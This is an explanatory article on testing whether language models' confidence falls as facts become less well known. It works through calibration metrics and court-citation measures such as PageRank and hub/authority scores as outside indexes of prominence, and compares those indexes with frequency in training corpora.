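# Does a language model's confidence track how well known a fact is? Tests using court-citation prominence and other outside measures

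## What would it mean for a model's confidence to track how well known a fact is?

Large language models store many facts from their training text, and they store famous facts better than obscure ones. A model's confidence tracks this difference if it falls as facts become less well known. Users can then tell which answers are more likely to be right. Otherwise, they see similar confidence in answers about famous and obscure facts, even though the obscure answers are wrong far more often. Researchers study this by ranking questions with an outside measure of how well known their subjects are, then comparing confidence with accuracy at each level. Court cases suit the purpose because judges cite earlier cases, and these citations leave a public record of which ones matter.

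The question "who wrote the opinion?" can be asked about both famous and obscure court cases. In *United States v. The Amistad* (1841), the Supreme Court freed a group of Africans who had seized the ship carrying them into slavery. Justice Joseph Story wrote the opinion, and many books and web pages repeat that fact. An obscure case might be a contract dispute that a federal district court decided decades ago and that hardly any later court has cited. That opinion also has a judge's name at the top, but who wrote it may be recorded almost nowhere else.

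A well-calibrated model would answer "Joseph Story" to the *Amistad* question with a confidence close to 1. For the contract dispute, it would either decline to answer or offer a name with a confidence of perhaps 0.05. Its confidence would need to match its chance of being right, even if it did not know the judge. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models this and other questions about thousands of federal cases. They describe calibration as models' ability to "know what they know".

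### The long tail, and answering from memory

A few items, the head, get a large share of all mentions in text, and a huge number of items in the long tail get a handful each. These counts roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item ranked hundredth gets about a hundredth as many mentions as the item ranked first. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) places rarely cited case law in the tail, along with rare diseases, languages with little text online, and historical facts that few people now discuss.

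The field has no agreed definition of the "tail" of little-known entities, and in practice researchers draw the line where their data allow. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for turning database facts into sentences, counts how many statements the database Wikidata holds about each entity. By that count, London and Google are in the well-known "head", and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is in the tail. The cutoff is a convenience, since prominence varies continuously.

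The relevant tests are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without a search engine or supplied documents. If the model looked up a court case, as a lawyer would prefer, the judge's name would come from the page it found, and the test would mostly measure how well it searches.

A closed-book answer that conflicts with the facts counts as a hallucination, though the word has other uses. Dahl and colleagues separate factual errors from answers that contradict the prompt, such as a bad summary of a court opinion the user has pasted in, and from answers that depart from the training text. A model can hallucinate in the factual sense while writing sensible prose. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave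 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

That prompt invited an abstention, meaning an explicit refusal to answer or an admission of not knowing. Dahl and colleagues count abstentions as non-hallucinations, which seems right, but it means that a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by refusing everything. Abstaining helps only where the answer would probably have been wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes the trade explicit. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

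p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so answering pays only when p exceeds τ. With τ at 0.85, a model that has a 98% chance of naming Story correctly expects to gain 0.13 by answering. A model with a 5% chance on the contract dispute expects to lose 0.80. The rule is only as good as the model's estimate of p, though, and someone has to get that estimate out of the model.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence number

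Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. One measure of confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Suppose the answer is "Joseph Story", and the model gives "Joseph" a probability of 0.9 and then "Story" a probability of 0.4. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.36. But products shrink as answers get longer, so the model would look less confident about a judge with a long name than about one with a short name. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews these methods, notes that researchers usually correct for length. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

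A token probability applies to a particular string of words, so "Story", "Justice Story" and "Joseph Story" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. It also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In practice, many proprietary models don't expose their token probabilities to users, as *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) points out.

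Researchers can get around this secrecy by measuring sampling agreement. They ask the same question many times with some randomness switched on and count how often the replies match the model's most likely answer. Dahl and colleagues take that answer from a run with the randomness switched off. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the most frequent answer among the samples, so 6 matches out of 10 give a confidence of 0.6. Sampling can reveal uncertainty that the model's wording doesn't show. In the birthday example, the model gave three dates without hedging, but no two of them agreed.

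Sampling takes many queries per question, and someone has to decide which replies count as the same. Exact string matching would treat "Story" and "Justice Story" as a disagreement and understate the confidence. The more serious weakness, which Terven and colleagues mention, is that sampling doesn't detect consistent errors. A model that wrongly names Joseph Story as the author of the contract opinion ten times out of ten still scores 1.0. A related method rewords the question and checks whether the answer stays the same. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that simple agreement of this kind was badly calibrated and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

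The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Kim and Kang's prompt requests a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that stated confidence tends to be too high, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that prompting alone does not reliably fix this. When Kim and Kang also gave models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability, the stated numbers barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

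Earlier studies disagree about which method is best, and Kim and Kang's experiment suggests one reason. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text before the answer reversed whether the token score or the stated number was better calibrated. So a finding that "confidence" does or doesn't track prominence is specific to the measure used and how it was obtained.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

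Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, whichever number one uses for confidence. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) compares it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance. Calibration in this sense describes a large set of forecasts or answers, not a single one.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

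ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, aₖ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and cₖ is the bin's average confidence. Ten bins are typical. Kim and Kang divide the confidence scale into ten bins of equal width. Dahl and colleagues instead put an equal number of answers in each bin and subtract an estimate of the bias that the procedure introduces.

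Suppose a model answers 100 questions about court opinions, and the answers are divided into three bins. Every answer in a bin has the same confidence. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

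ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14

On average, the model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points, and most of that error comes from the highest-confidence bin. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.14. Only the individual bins show that every gap in this example is in the direction of overconfidence.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

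Suppose the same model had given a confidence of 0.55 to all 100 answers. It got 55 of them right, so its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

This flat model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the three-bin example there are 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs of correct and wrong answers. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,275 of them and ties in 825, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. Replacing the model's confidences of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 with the true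 rates of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.68, because the answers would stay in the same order.

The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The three-bin model scores 0.241, and about half of that comes from the 15 wrong answers to which it gave 0.90. The flat model scores 0.248, slightly worse in spite of its perfect ECE. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability and can't do as well with a trick like the constant 0.55. The drawback, as Terven and colleagues point out, is that an improved Brier score doesn't by itself show that calibration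 improved. The ranking may have improved instead.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation that bears directly on prominence, with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. An estimator that always reported the average accuracy got an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, just like the flat model. A second estimator used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. It got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

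The prominence of a case is a fair guide to how hard a question about it will be. A model whose confidence depended only on prominence could therefore do well on both measures while assigning the same confidence to the wrong judge as to the right one. Confidence that tracks prominence is useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is true.

### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that a model "knows it is weaker on obscure facts", the statement could mean any of these:

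- Accuracy rises with prominence.
- Confidence rises with prominence.
- The gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant across levels of prominence.

Evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another. More invented numbers show why it shouldn't:

| Prominence of the case | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
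| Tail | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Accuracy and confidence both fall as cases become less prominent, but from head to tail accuracy drops by 70 points and confidence by only 30. A researcher who correlated confidence with prominence would get a strong positive result and could correctly report that the model is less sure about obscure cases, but the correlation would not show that confidence falls too little. A user who reads a confidence of 0.65 in the tail as "probably right" will be wrong four times out of five. Confidence in the tail would have to fall to 0.25 to keep the gap between confidence and accuracy at its head value of 0.05.

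A model that was 30 percentage points too confident at every level of prominence would be badly calibrated, but its confidence would still fall by as much as its accuracy as facts became more obscure. Subtracting 0.30 from its confidence everywhere would correct the error. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is wider for more obscure facts, subtracting the same amount everywhere won't correct it.

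A pooled ECE, computed over all items at once, can miss the problem. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.60. Half concern famous cases, with 80% of those answers correct, and half concern obscure cases, with 40% correct. Overall, 60% of the answers are correct, so the ECE is zero, even though the model's confidence is 20 points too low on the famous cases and 20 points too high on the obscure ones. This is why items are sorted by prominence before calibration is measured.

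In real data too, accuracy can rise with prominence while confidence does not. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often the products that models recommended were in the shop's catalogue. As the items users wanted became less popular, the share found in Amazon's catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude, but average stated confidence hardly changed. *TailNLG*, by contrast, found that models had higher perplexity on obscure (tail) entities than on well-known (head) ones, which means that they gave the words lower probability. Token probabilities did reflect obscurity in that case, though the comparison can't show whether they fell as much as they should have.

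The three claims above are about item prominence, which is how well known the thing asked about is, such as the *Amistad* case. Answer prominence is how well known the answer is, such as Joseph Story. A model that credits Story with the forgotten contract opinion has given a prominent answer about an obscure item. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the option that the model picked. Confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, but accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular picks to 0.03 for the most popular. This result doesn't contradict the usual pattern, because it concerns answer prominence rather than item prominence.

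### Why the measure of prominence has to come from outside the model

The natural way to measure how well known a fact is would be to count how often the case, or the fact about its author, appears in the model's training data. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can do that. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose the size, language mix and subject mix of their training data, give outsiders access to it, and provide enough detail for someone to replicate it. The average score was 15%, and eight developers met none of the five criteria.

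The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a requirement enforced since 2 August 2026. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site, the summary has to list the top 10% of scraped domain names by volume of data. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information. Even a perfect summary might show that a model had trained on a website full of court opinions, but it would be too coarse to show how many times *Amistad* came up.

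Researchers therefore use a prominence index, a score they compute from a public source. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) say they use outside statistics because the training data are inaccessible. They measure the popularity of films, songs and basketball players by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on each. For Supreme Court cases, Dahl and colleagues use PageRank, a network score that is high for cases cited by other high-scoring cases. These indexes are only proxies for training-data frequency, and how closely they match it has to be tested.

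A test of whether confidence tracks fame needs a measure of fame from outside the model. Asking the model which cases are famous would be circular, because its sense of familiarity is what is being tested. A model that wrongly "recognised" the contract dispute would rate the case as well known, and its confident mistake would then count as an error about a famous case. The tail would contain mainly cases the model already found unfamiliar, where its confidence could look appropriately low. Ni and colleagues had models estimate popularity themselves, and they consider this a reasonable alternative when the aim is to repair a confidence score.

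## How is the prominence of a court case computed from citations?

American judges justify their decisions by citing earlier ones. Under *stare decisis*, the principle that courts should follow precedent, an argument is stronger if a previous court has accepted it. *Continuity and change in US legal tradition* (Ash, Chiopris and colleagues, 2026) explains that precedent from a federal judge's own circuit, a region with its own court of appeals, is binding, so the judge must follow it, while precedent from other circuits is only persuasive.

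Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, treat each citation as "a latent judgment" that the earlier case helps to resolve the present dispute. They count a citation the same way even if the judge disagrees with the earlier case or explains why it doesn't apply, because a precedent that judges still argue about is still relevant. This choice probably matters little in their data, since the average Supreme Court opinion receives about nine citations from later ones, and only about one of the nine discusses it in any substance.

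Researchers represent citations as a network in which each opinion is a node and each citation is an arrow from the citing case to the cited one. The network is directed because one case can cite another without being cited in return. Judges almost always cite earlier cases, so nearly all the arrows point back in time.

Fowler and colleagues used Shepard's, a commercial citation service, to build a citation network from 26,681 majority opinions that the Supreme Court issued between 1791 and 2005. The Caselaw Access Project, which put Harvard Law School Library's collection of court decisions online, used a program to extract the citations from the text of each opinion. *Caselaw Access Project Citation Graph* (Fitzpatrick, 2020) announced the resulting file of links among 6.7 million cases.

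### From counting citations to PageRank

The simplest prominence index is the number of citations a case has received. It is easy to check, but it gives a citation from a landmark ruling the same weight as one from an opinion that no later case has cited. *Citation Stats* (2016), from Free Law Project, the non-profit behind the CourtListener database of opinions, points out that a case with many citations from never-cited cases may matter less than one with a few citations from very popular cases. The popularity of the citing cases also depends on which cases cite them, so one has to compute all the scores together.

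PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, does this by imagining a reader who wanders through the network. The reader opens a case at random, picks one of its citations at random, opens that case, and carries on. At each step the reader follows another citation with probability d, the damping factor, and otherwise gives up and jumps to a case chosen at random from the whole network. A case's PageRank is the share of steps that the reader spends on it in the long run. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, apply the standard equation to federal cases:

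PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σⱼ PR(j)/L(j)

Here N is the number of cases in the network, the sum runs over every case j that cites case i, and L(j) is the number of cases that j cites. Dividing by L(j) splits each case's influence equally among the cases it cites, so a citation counts for more in an opinion that cites two precedents than in one that cites two hundred.

Davidson and colleagues set d to 0.85, the usual value. At that value, a reader who never reaches a dead end follows between five and six citations on average before jumping elsewhere.

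Take four invented cases, from oldest to newest A, B, C and D. B cites A. C cites A and B. D cites A and C. A cites nothing, so a reader who arrives there has nowhere to go, and the equation as written would lose A's weight. The usual repair is to spread that weight evenly over all four cases. With d at 0.85, the equations are:

PR(A) = 0.0375 + 0.2125 PR(A) + 0.85 PR(B) + 0.425 PR(C) + 0.425 PR(D)

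PR(B) = 0.0375 + 0.2125 PR(A) + 0.425 PR(C)

PR(C) = 0.0375 + 0.2125 PR(A) + 0.425 PR(D)

PR(D) = 0.0375 + 0.2125 PR(A)

The 0.0375 is each case's share of the random jumps (0.15/4), and the 0.2125 is its share of A's weight (0.85/4). B cites only A and passes 0.85 of its score to it. C and D each cite two cases and pass 0.425 of their own score to each.

A computer solves these equations by repeatedly correcting a guess. It starts by giving every case a score of 0.25 and puts those values into the right-hand sides. The first pass gives A 0.516, B and C 0.197 each, and D 0.091. B and C tie because the cases citing them started with equal scores. The second pass uses the new scores and gives B 0.231 and C 0.186. After more passes, the scores settle at about 0.457 for A, 0.216 for B, 0.192 for C and 0.135 for D. Davidson and colleagues needed 30 to 50 passes for the federal network.

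B and C have one citation each, from different cases that each cite two precedents. B ranks higher because C, which cites B, has a citation, while D, which cites C, has none. D still scores 0.135 because the reader sometimes lands on it by chance.

### Hubs and authorities

Fowler and colleagues also wanted to weight citations by their source, but they chose a different method. They first considered eigenvector centrality, in which a case's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of the cases that cite it. A case that has never been cited therefore scores zero and adds nothing to the scores of the cases it cites. Recent opinions often haven't had time to be cited, so eigenvector centrality understates the prominence of the cases they cite. PageRank's random jumps reduce this problem by giving every case a score above zero to pass on.

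Their solution was a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 1999 for searching the web. It gives each case two scores. The authority score is high for a case that good hubs cite, and the hub score is high for a case that cites good authorities:

authority(i) ∝ Σ hub(j), over the cases j that cite i

hub(i) ∝ Σ authority(j), over the cases j that i cites

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Like PageRank's definitions, these are circular, and repeated passes solve them. Fowler and colleagues call the authority score inward relevance and the hub score outward relevance. The table gives all the measures for the four invented cases, with the authority and hub scores each scaled so that their squares sum to 1.

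| Case | Citations received | PageRank | Authority | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.457 | 0.888 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.216 | 0.325 | 0.460 |
| C | 1 | 0.192 | 0.325 | 0.628 |
| D | 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.628 |

B and C now tie because the authority score weights a citing case by the strength of the authorities it cites, and C and D cite equally strong ones. D shares the highest hub score even though no case cites it. Unlike the authority score, PageRank weights a citing case by the citations it has itself received.

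To test the scores, Fowler and colleagues used each case's score in one year to predict its citations in the next. Authority predicted citations by the Supreme Court better than raw counts or eigenvector centrality did, and it was one of the two best measures for the federal appeals courts and for state courts. Raw counts also did reasonably well. Fowler and colleagues didn't test PageRank, so the results don't show whether it is better or worse than authority. They also predicted only citations by judges, which are one kind of prominence.

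### The Caselaw Access Project's percentile

The Caselaw Access Project provides a ready-made score. *Introducing CAP Case Analysis* (Fitzpatrick, 2020) describes it as a measure of a case's "all-time significance" in the project's citation graph, which covers the whole collection, including both state and federal courts.

The Caselaw Access Project's *Data Formats* page defines two measures of a case's prominence. The raw score is the probability of reaching the case by starting at a random case and following random citations. The documentation doesn't give the damping factor. The percentile is the share of cases with a lower raw score. A sample record has a raw score of 0.0000000577 and a percentile of 0.32, so about a third of cases score lower. If the raw scores of all 6.7 million cases sum to 1, the average is about 0.00000015, and this case's score is about 40% of that.

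Cases that nobody has cited have no PageRank field in the data, and the documentation treats their rank as 0. The textbook equation would give them a small positive score, like D's. Dropping these cases would remove the most obscure ones in the collection, which a study of the long tail needs most, and there could be many of them. Adusumilli, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Modern United States Federal Case Law*, found that 299,973 of the 1.3 million federal opinions in CourtListener were isolated in the citation network.

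A case's percentile also depends on which cases it is compared with. Fowler and colleagues put the authority of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), a landmark abortion decision, at the 64th percentile in a network of 83 abortion cases, but at the 97.5th among all 26,681 Supreme Court opinions. Most of the other 82 cases were older and had had more time to gather citations about abortion law. The full network also counted citations to *Casey* from other areas of law.

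Dahl and colleagues' PageRank scores for Supreme Court cases are percentiles among all American cases. Supreme Court cases dominate the thousand most central federal opinions that Adusumilli and colleagues identified, and they probably cluster in the upper percentiles of the whole collection too. A Supreme Court case at the 90th percentile of all American cases may therefore rank well below the top tenth of the Court's own decisions.

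### How far the measures disagree

The largest comparison of citation measures is in *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph from 100 Million Ukrainian Court Decisions* (Ovcharov, 2026). It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.70 between citation degree and PageRank, 0.56 between degree and authority, and 0.34 between PageRank and authority. Article 19 of Ukraine's constitution ranked 42nd by raw citation count but third by PageRank, because it connects administrative, civil and constitutional law.

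These figures don't transfer directly to American precedents. Ukrainian courts mainly cite legislation, so the graph's nodes are 9,362 articles of law, and a link joins two articles when at least ten decisions cite both. The links have no direction, unlike a citation from one case to another.

Patents are closer in that respect, since later ones cite earlier ones. *Case study to approaches to finding patterns in citation networks* (2014) reports a correlation of 0.80 between patents' citation counts and their PageRank. The top three patents by PageRank were all among the top four by citation count. But a patent with 47 citations ranked 342nd by count and tenth by PageRank.

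For Supreme Court cases, Fowler and colleagues found that citation counts explained only about 23% of the variation in authority. That figure probably exaggerates how much the two measures disagree, because it comes from fitting a straight line between a heavily skewed count and a percentile. Such a line fits badly even when both measures rank the cases in nearly the same order.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Davidson and colleagues studied which federal district judges are promoted to the appeals courts. Each standard-deviation increase in the average PageRank of a judge's opinions was associated with about 26% higher odds of promotion, while the raw number of citations to those opinions had no detectable effect. The PageRank result was sensitive to a few extreme cases, whose scores the researchers capped. Without the cap, the estimated effect was about a third as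 large.

The measures would probably agree on how to sort most cases into broad bands, such as famous, middling and obscure. A study that relies on the exact order of individual cases should check its result with more than one measure.

### A few cases hold most of the weight

Davidson and colleagues' network contains 740,887 cases from the federal district courts, the appeals courts and the Supreme Court from 1880 onwards, linked by 5,183,294 citations, or about seven per case. That average is misleading because a few landmark cases have PageRank scores orders of magnitude higher than the typical case's.

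Before the researchers capped extreme scores, the highest was 47 standard deviations above the mean. That figure seems to be an average over one judge's opinions, so some individual cases may have scored even higher. In a normal distribution, only about one value in a billion is more than six standard deviations above the mean. Capping scores at the 99th percentile lowered the maximum to about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

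Citations are also spread unevenly among the Supreme Court's own opinions. In Fowler and colleagues' data, half of the opinions had five or fewer citations from later majority opinions, three-quarters had eleven or fewer, and the most cited had 355.

The exact numbers depend on who built the network. Ash and colleagues count 8.3 million citations among 760,000 federal opinions, over 50% more than Davidson and colleagues found among nearly the same number of opinions. Two studies that both report "PageRank in the federal courts" may therefore give the same case different scores.

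### What the score gets wrong

New cases score too low because later courts have had little time to cite them. Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, computed PageRank for 209 cases about fair use, the rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. They give the example of *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. Most legal scholars consider it highly significant, but it had few citations at the time of the study. PageRank doesn't account for a case's age, so a two-year-old case with ten citations gets the same score as a century-old case with ten citations of equal weight.

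Old cases have the opposite advantage, because a reader who follows citations can only move back in time. Weight therefore moves towards older cases, as it does towards A in the worked example. In Fowler and colleagues' network, the twenty cases with the highest authority scores had a median age of 64 years.

Old cases are also at a disadvantage because a precedent that judges once cited constantly may receive hardly any new citations as it ages, though it keeps its existing ones. Ash and colleagues cite research that treats precedent as a kind of capital whose citation value declines over the years.

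*Dennis v. United States* (1951) and *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959) were rulings against people accused of Communist ties. Their citation counts climbed until the 1970s and then levelled off, but their authority scores fell from about 1973, largely because the cases that cited them had become weaker hubs. Fowler and colleagues could see the decline because they recalculated the scores for every year. A single all-time score, like the Caselaw Access Project's, can't show when a case was important.

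Judges frequently cite some cases that few other people have heard of. Adusumilli and colleagues ranked federal opinions by combining three network measures, including eigenvector centrality but not PageRank. The top three were *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, *Celotex v. Catrett* and *Matsushita v. Zenith*, all from 1986. They set out when a judge may decide a civil case without a trial, a question that comes up in many kinds of dispute, from libel to faulty products. *Brown v. Board of Education*, which outlawed racial segregation in public schools, isn't in the top ten.

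*Brown* is also missing from Fowler and colleagues' twenty highest authority scores, most of which belong to First Amendment cases. The subjects of the top-ranked cases change with the Court's work. In 1955, nineteen of the top twenty concerned Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. A citation index measures which cases judges needed in their work, and it doesn't count the news stories, textbooks and films that made *Brown* or *Amistad* famous.

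Converting scores to percentiles also distorts them, because percentiles keep the order of the cases but not the distances between them. In Fowler and colleagues' data, the 50th percentile of citation counts is 5 citations, the 75th is 11, and the 100th is 355. A chart with percentiles on the horizontal axis gives the 6-citation difference and the 344-citation difference the same width.

Dahl and colleagues plot the models' error rates against PageRank percentile, and the rates drop sharply past about the 90th percentile. Some of that drop may come from the scale. If errors fell steadily with each doubling of a case's PageRank, the line would still steepen towards the right, where each percentile covers more doublings. Plotting errors against the logarithm of PageRank would help show how much of the drop is due to the scale. Ho and colleagues use a logarithmic scale to display their fair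 use cases, and the gap between the landmark Supreme Court decisions and the mass of district court opinions remains visible.

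## How well does prominence stand in for frequency in training data?

A citation index can stand in for training-data frequency only if heavily cited cases also appear often in the text that models train on. There is good reason to expect this, because American judicial opinions are free of copyright and available in bulk, and one component of the Pile, an open training corpus, consists of opinions from CourtListener. Each citation in those opinions is a mention of the cited case, so if 300 of them cite *Amistad*, the case appears in the corpus at least 300 times. Wikipedia page views, a common index in other fields, have no such direct link, since opening an article adds nothing to a training corpus.

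The argument supports raw citation counts more than PageRank, which gives extra weight to citations from highly cited cases. Each mention of a case adds equally to its frequency in the training text, whether the mention comes from a landmark ruling or an obscure one. PageRank's weighting may still help a little, because textbooks and websites reprint landmark opinions, including the citations in them. But developers usually remove duplicate text before training, which would reduce this benefit.

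A bigger limitation is that a citation contains little information about the case. The standard form is *United States v. The Amistad*, 40 U.S. 518 (1841), which gives the parties, the volume and page of the reporter (the printed series of opinions), and the year. It doesn't give the outcome or name Joseph Story, who wrote the opinion. Lawyers normally add a judge's name only when they cite a concurrence or a dissent, so a judge named in a citation is often not the author of the main opinion. Outcomes are stated somewhat more often, because some citing opinions explain what the earlier case decided, though Fowler and colleagues found that most don't discuss it in any substance. A citation index could therefore track mentions of a case closely and still be a poor guide to how often the training text states who wrote the opinion.

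### Checks against open training corpora

To check a measure of prominence against frequency in training data, researchers need a corpus they can search. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models under the name Dolma. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for two recent OLMo models. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types from Wikidata and counted how often the text contains each entity's name or one of its aliases. An alias such as "us" for the United States would also match the ordinary word, so they first had GPT-4.1 discard ambiguous aliases. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most.

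They compared these counts with views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the corpus ends. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Entity type | All 400 | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.557 |
| Locations | 0.826 | −0.022 | 0.701 |
| Organisations | 0.732 | 0.119 | 0.280 |
| Art | 0.713 | 0.137 | 0.160 |
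| Products | 0.688 | 0.269 | 0.343 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

Page views tracked frequency even more closely in a check against the Pile. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,400 Wikipedia pages at random. They removed commonplace and abstract concepts, ambiguous names such as "Apple", and pages of under 1,000 words. For the remaining 525 concepts, page views from 2010 to 2019 had a rank correlation of 0.814 with counts in the Pile.

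Database counts are much worse proxies for training frequency. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted how many Wikidata statements involve each entity in Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata with about five million entities, and how often an earlier version of Dolma mentions that entity. The rank correlation between the two counts was only 0.255. *TailNLG* uses a similar count of Wikidata statements to separate head from tail, so some of its "tail" entities may be fairly common in training text.

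In these studies, the measure closest to a citation count is the number of links that point to an entity in a network of facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts, each linking a subject to an object. For 35,868 entities, the rank correlation between incoming links and mentions in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles was 0.308. The two measures agreed best at the very top, where the United States ranked first on both, but ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 incoming links and only one mention.

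Legal citations should do better than 0.308, because a citation, unlike a database link, is text that mentions the entity. Another reason is that the articles Zhang and colleagues searched contain only about 100 million tokens, so many of the counts are small and partly due to chance. Neither reason shows how much better they would do.

### Why the figures disagree

The average of 0.755 for OLMo comes from a sample that includes only the top 4% and the bottom 4% of 5,000 entities of each type, ranked by number of mentions. If page views put all 200 popular entities above all 200 sparse ones but ordered them at random within each group, the rank correlation across all 400 would still be 0.75. The ranks from 1 to 400 have a variance of about 13,333 (400²/12). Each group's average rank is 100 places from the middle, so the difference between the groups accounts for 100² = 10,000 of that variance,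 a share of 10,000/13,333, or 0.75.

The pooled figure therefore shows that page views separate very common entities from very rare ones, but it gives little evidence of how well page views rank the entities in between. It is also probably higher than the correlation across all 5,000 entities. If mentions and page views were jointly normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.5 in the full set would be enough to produce 0.755 in a sample of the extremes.

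Within the sparse group, the sampling has the opposite effect, because the entities' frequencies are too similar to give a clear ranking. Under Zipf's law, the first of 5,000 entities has 200 times as many mentions as the 200th, while the 4,801st has only about 1.04 times as many as the 5,000th. Real counts don't follow the law exactly, but this difference helps explain why the correlation was 0.408 among popular entities and only 0.101 among sparse ones.

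An index correlates less strongly with true frequency when the items span a narrow range of frequencies, even if the index is no less accurate. If the logarithms of the true frequencies have a standard deviation of 2 and the index adds random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 1.5²) = 0.80. Among items whose log frequencies have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same amount of error reduces the correlation to 0.2/√(0.2² + 1.5²) = 0.13.

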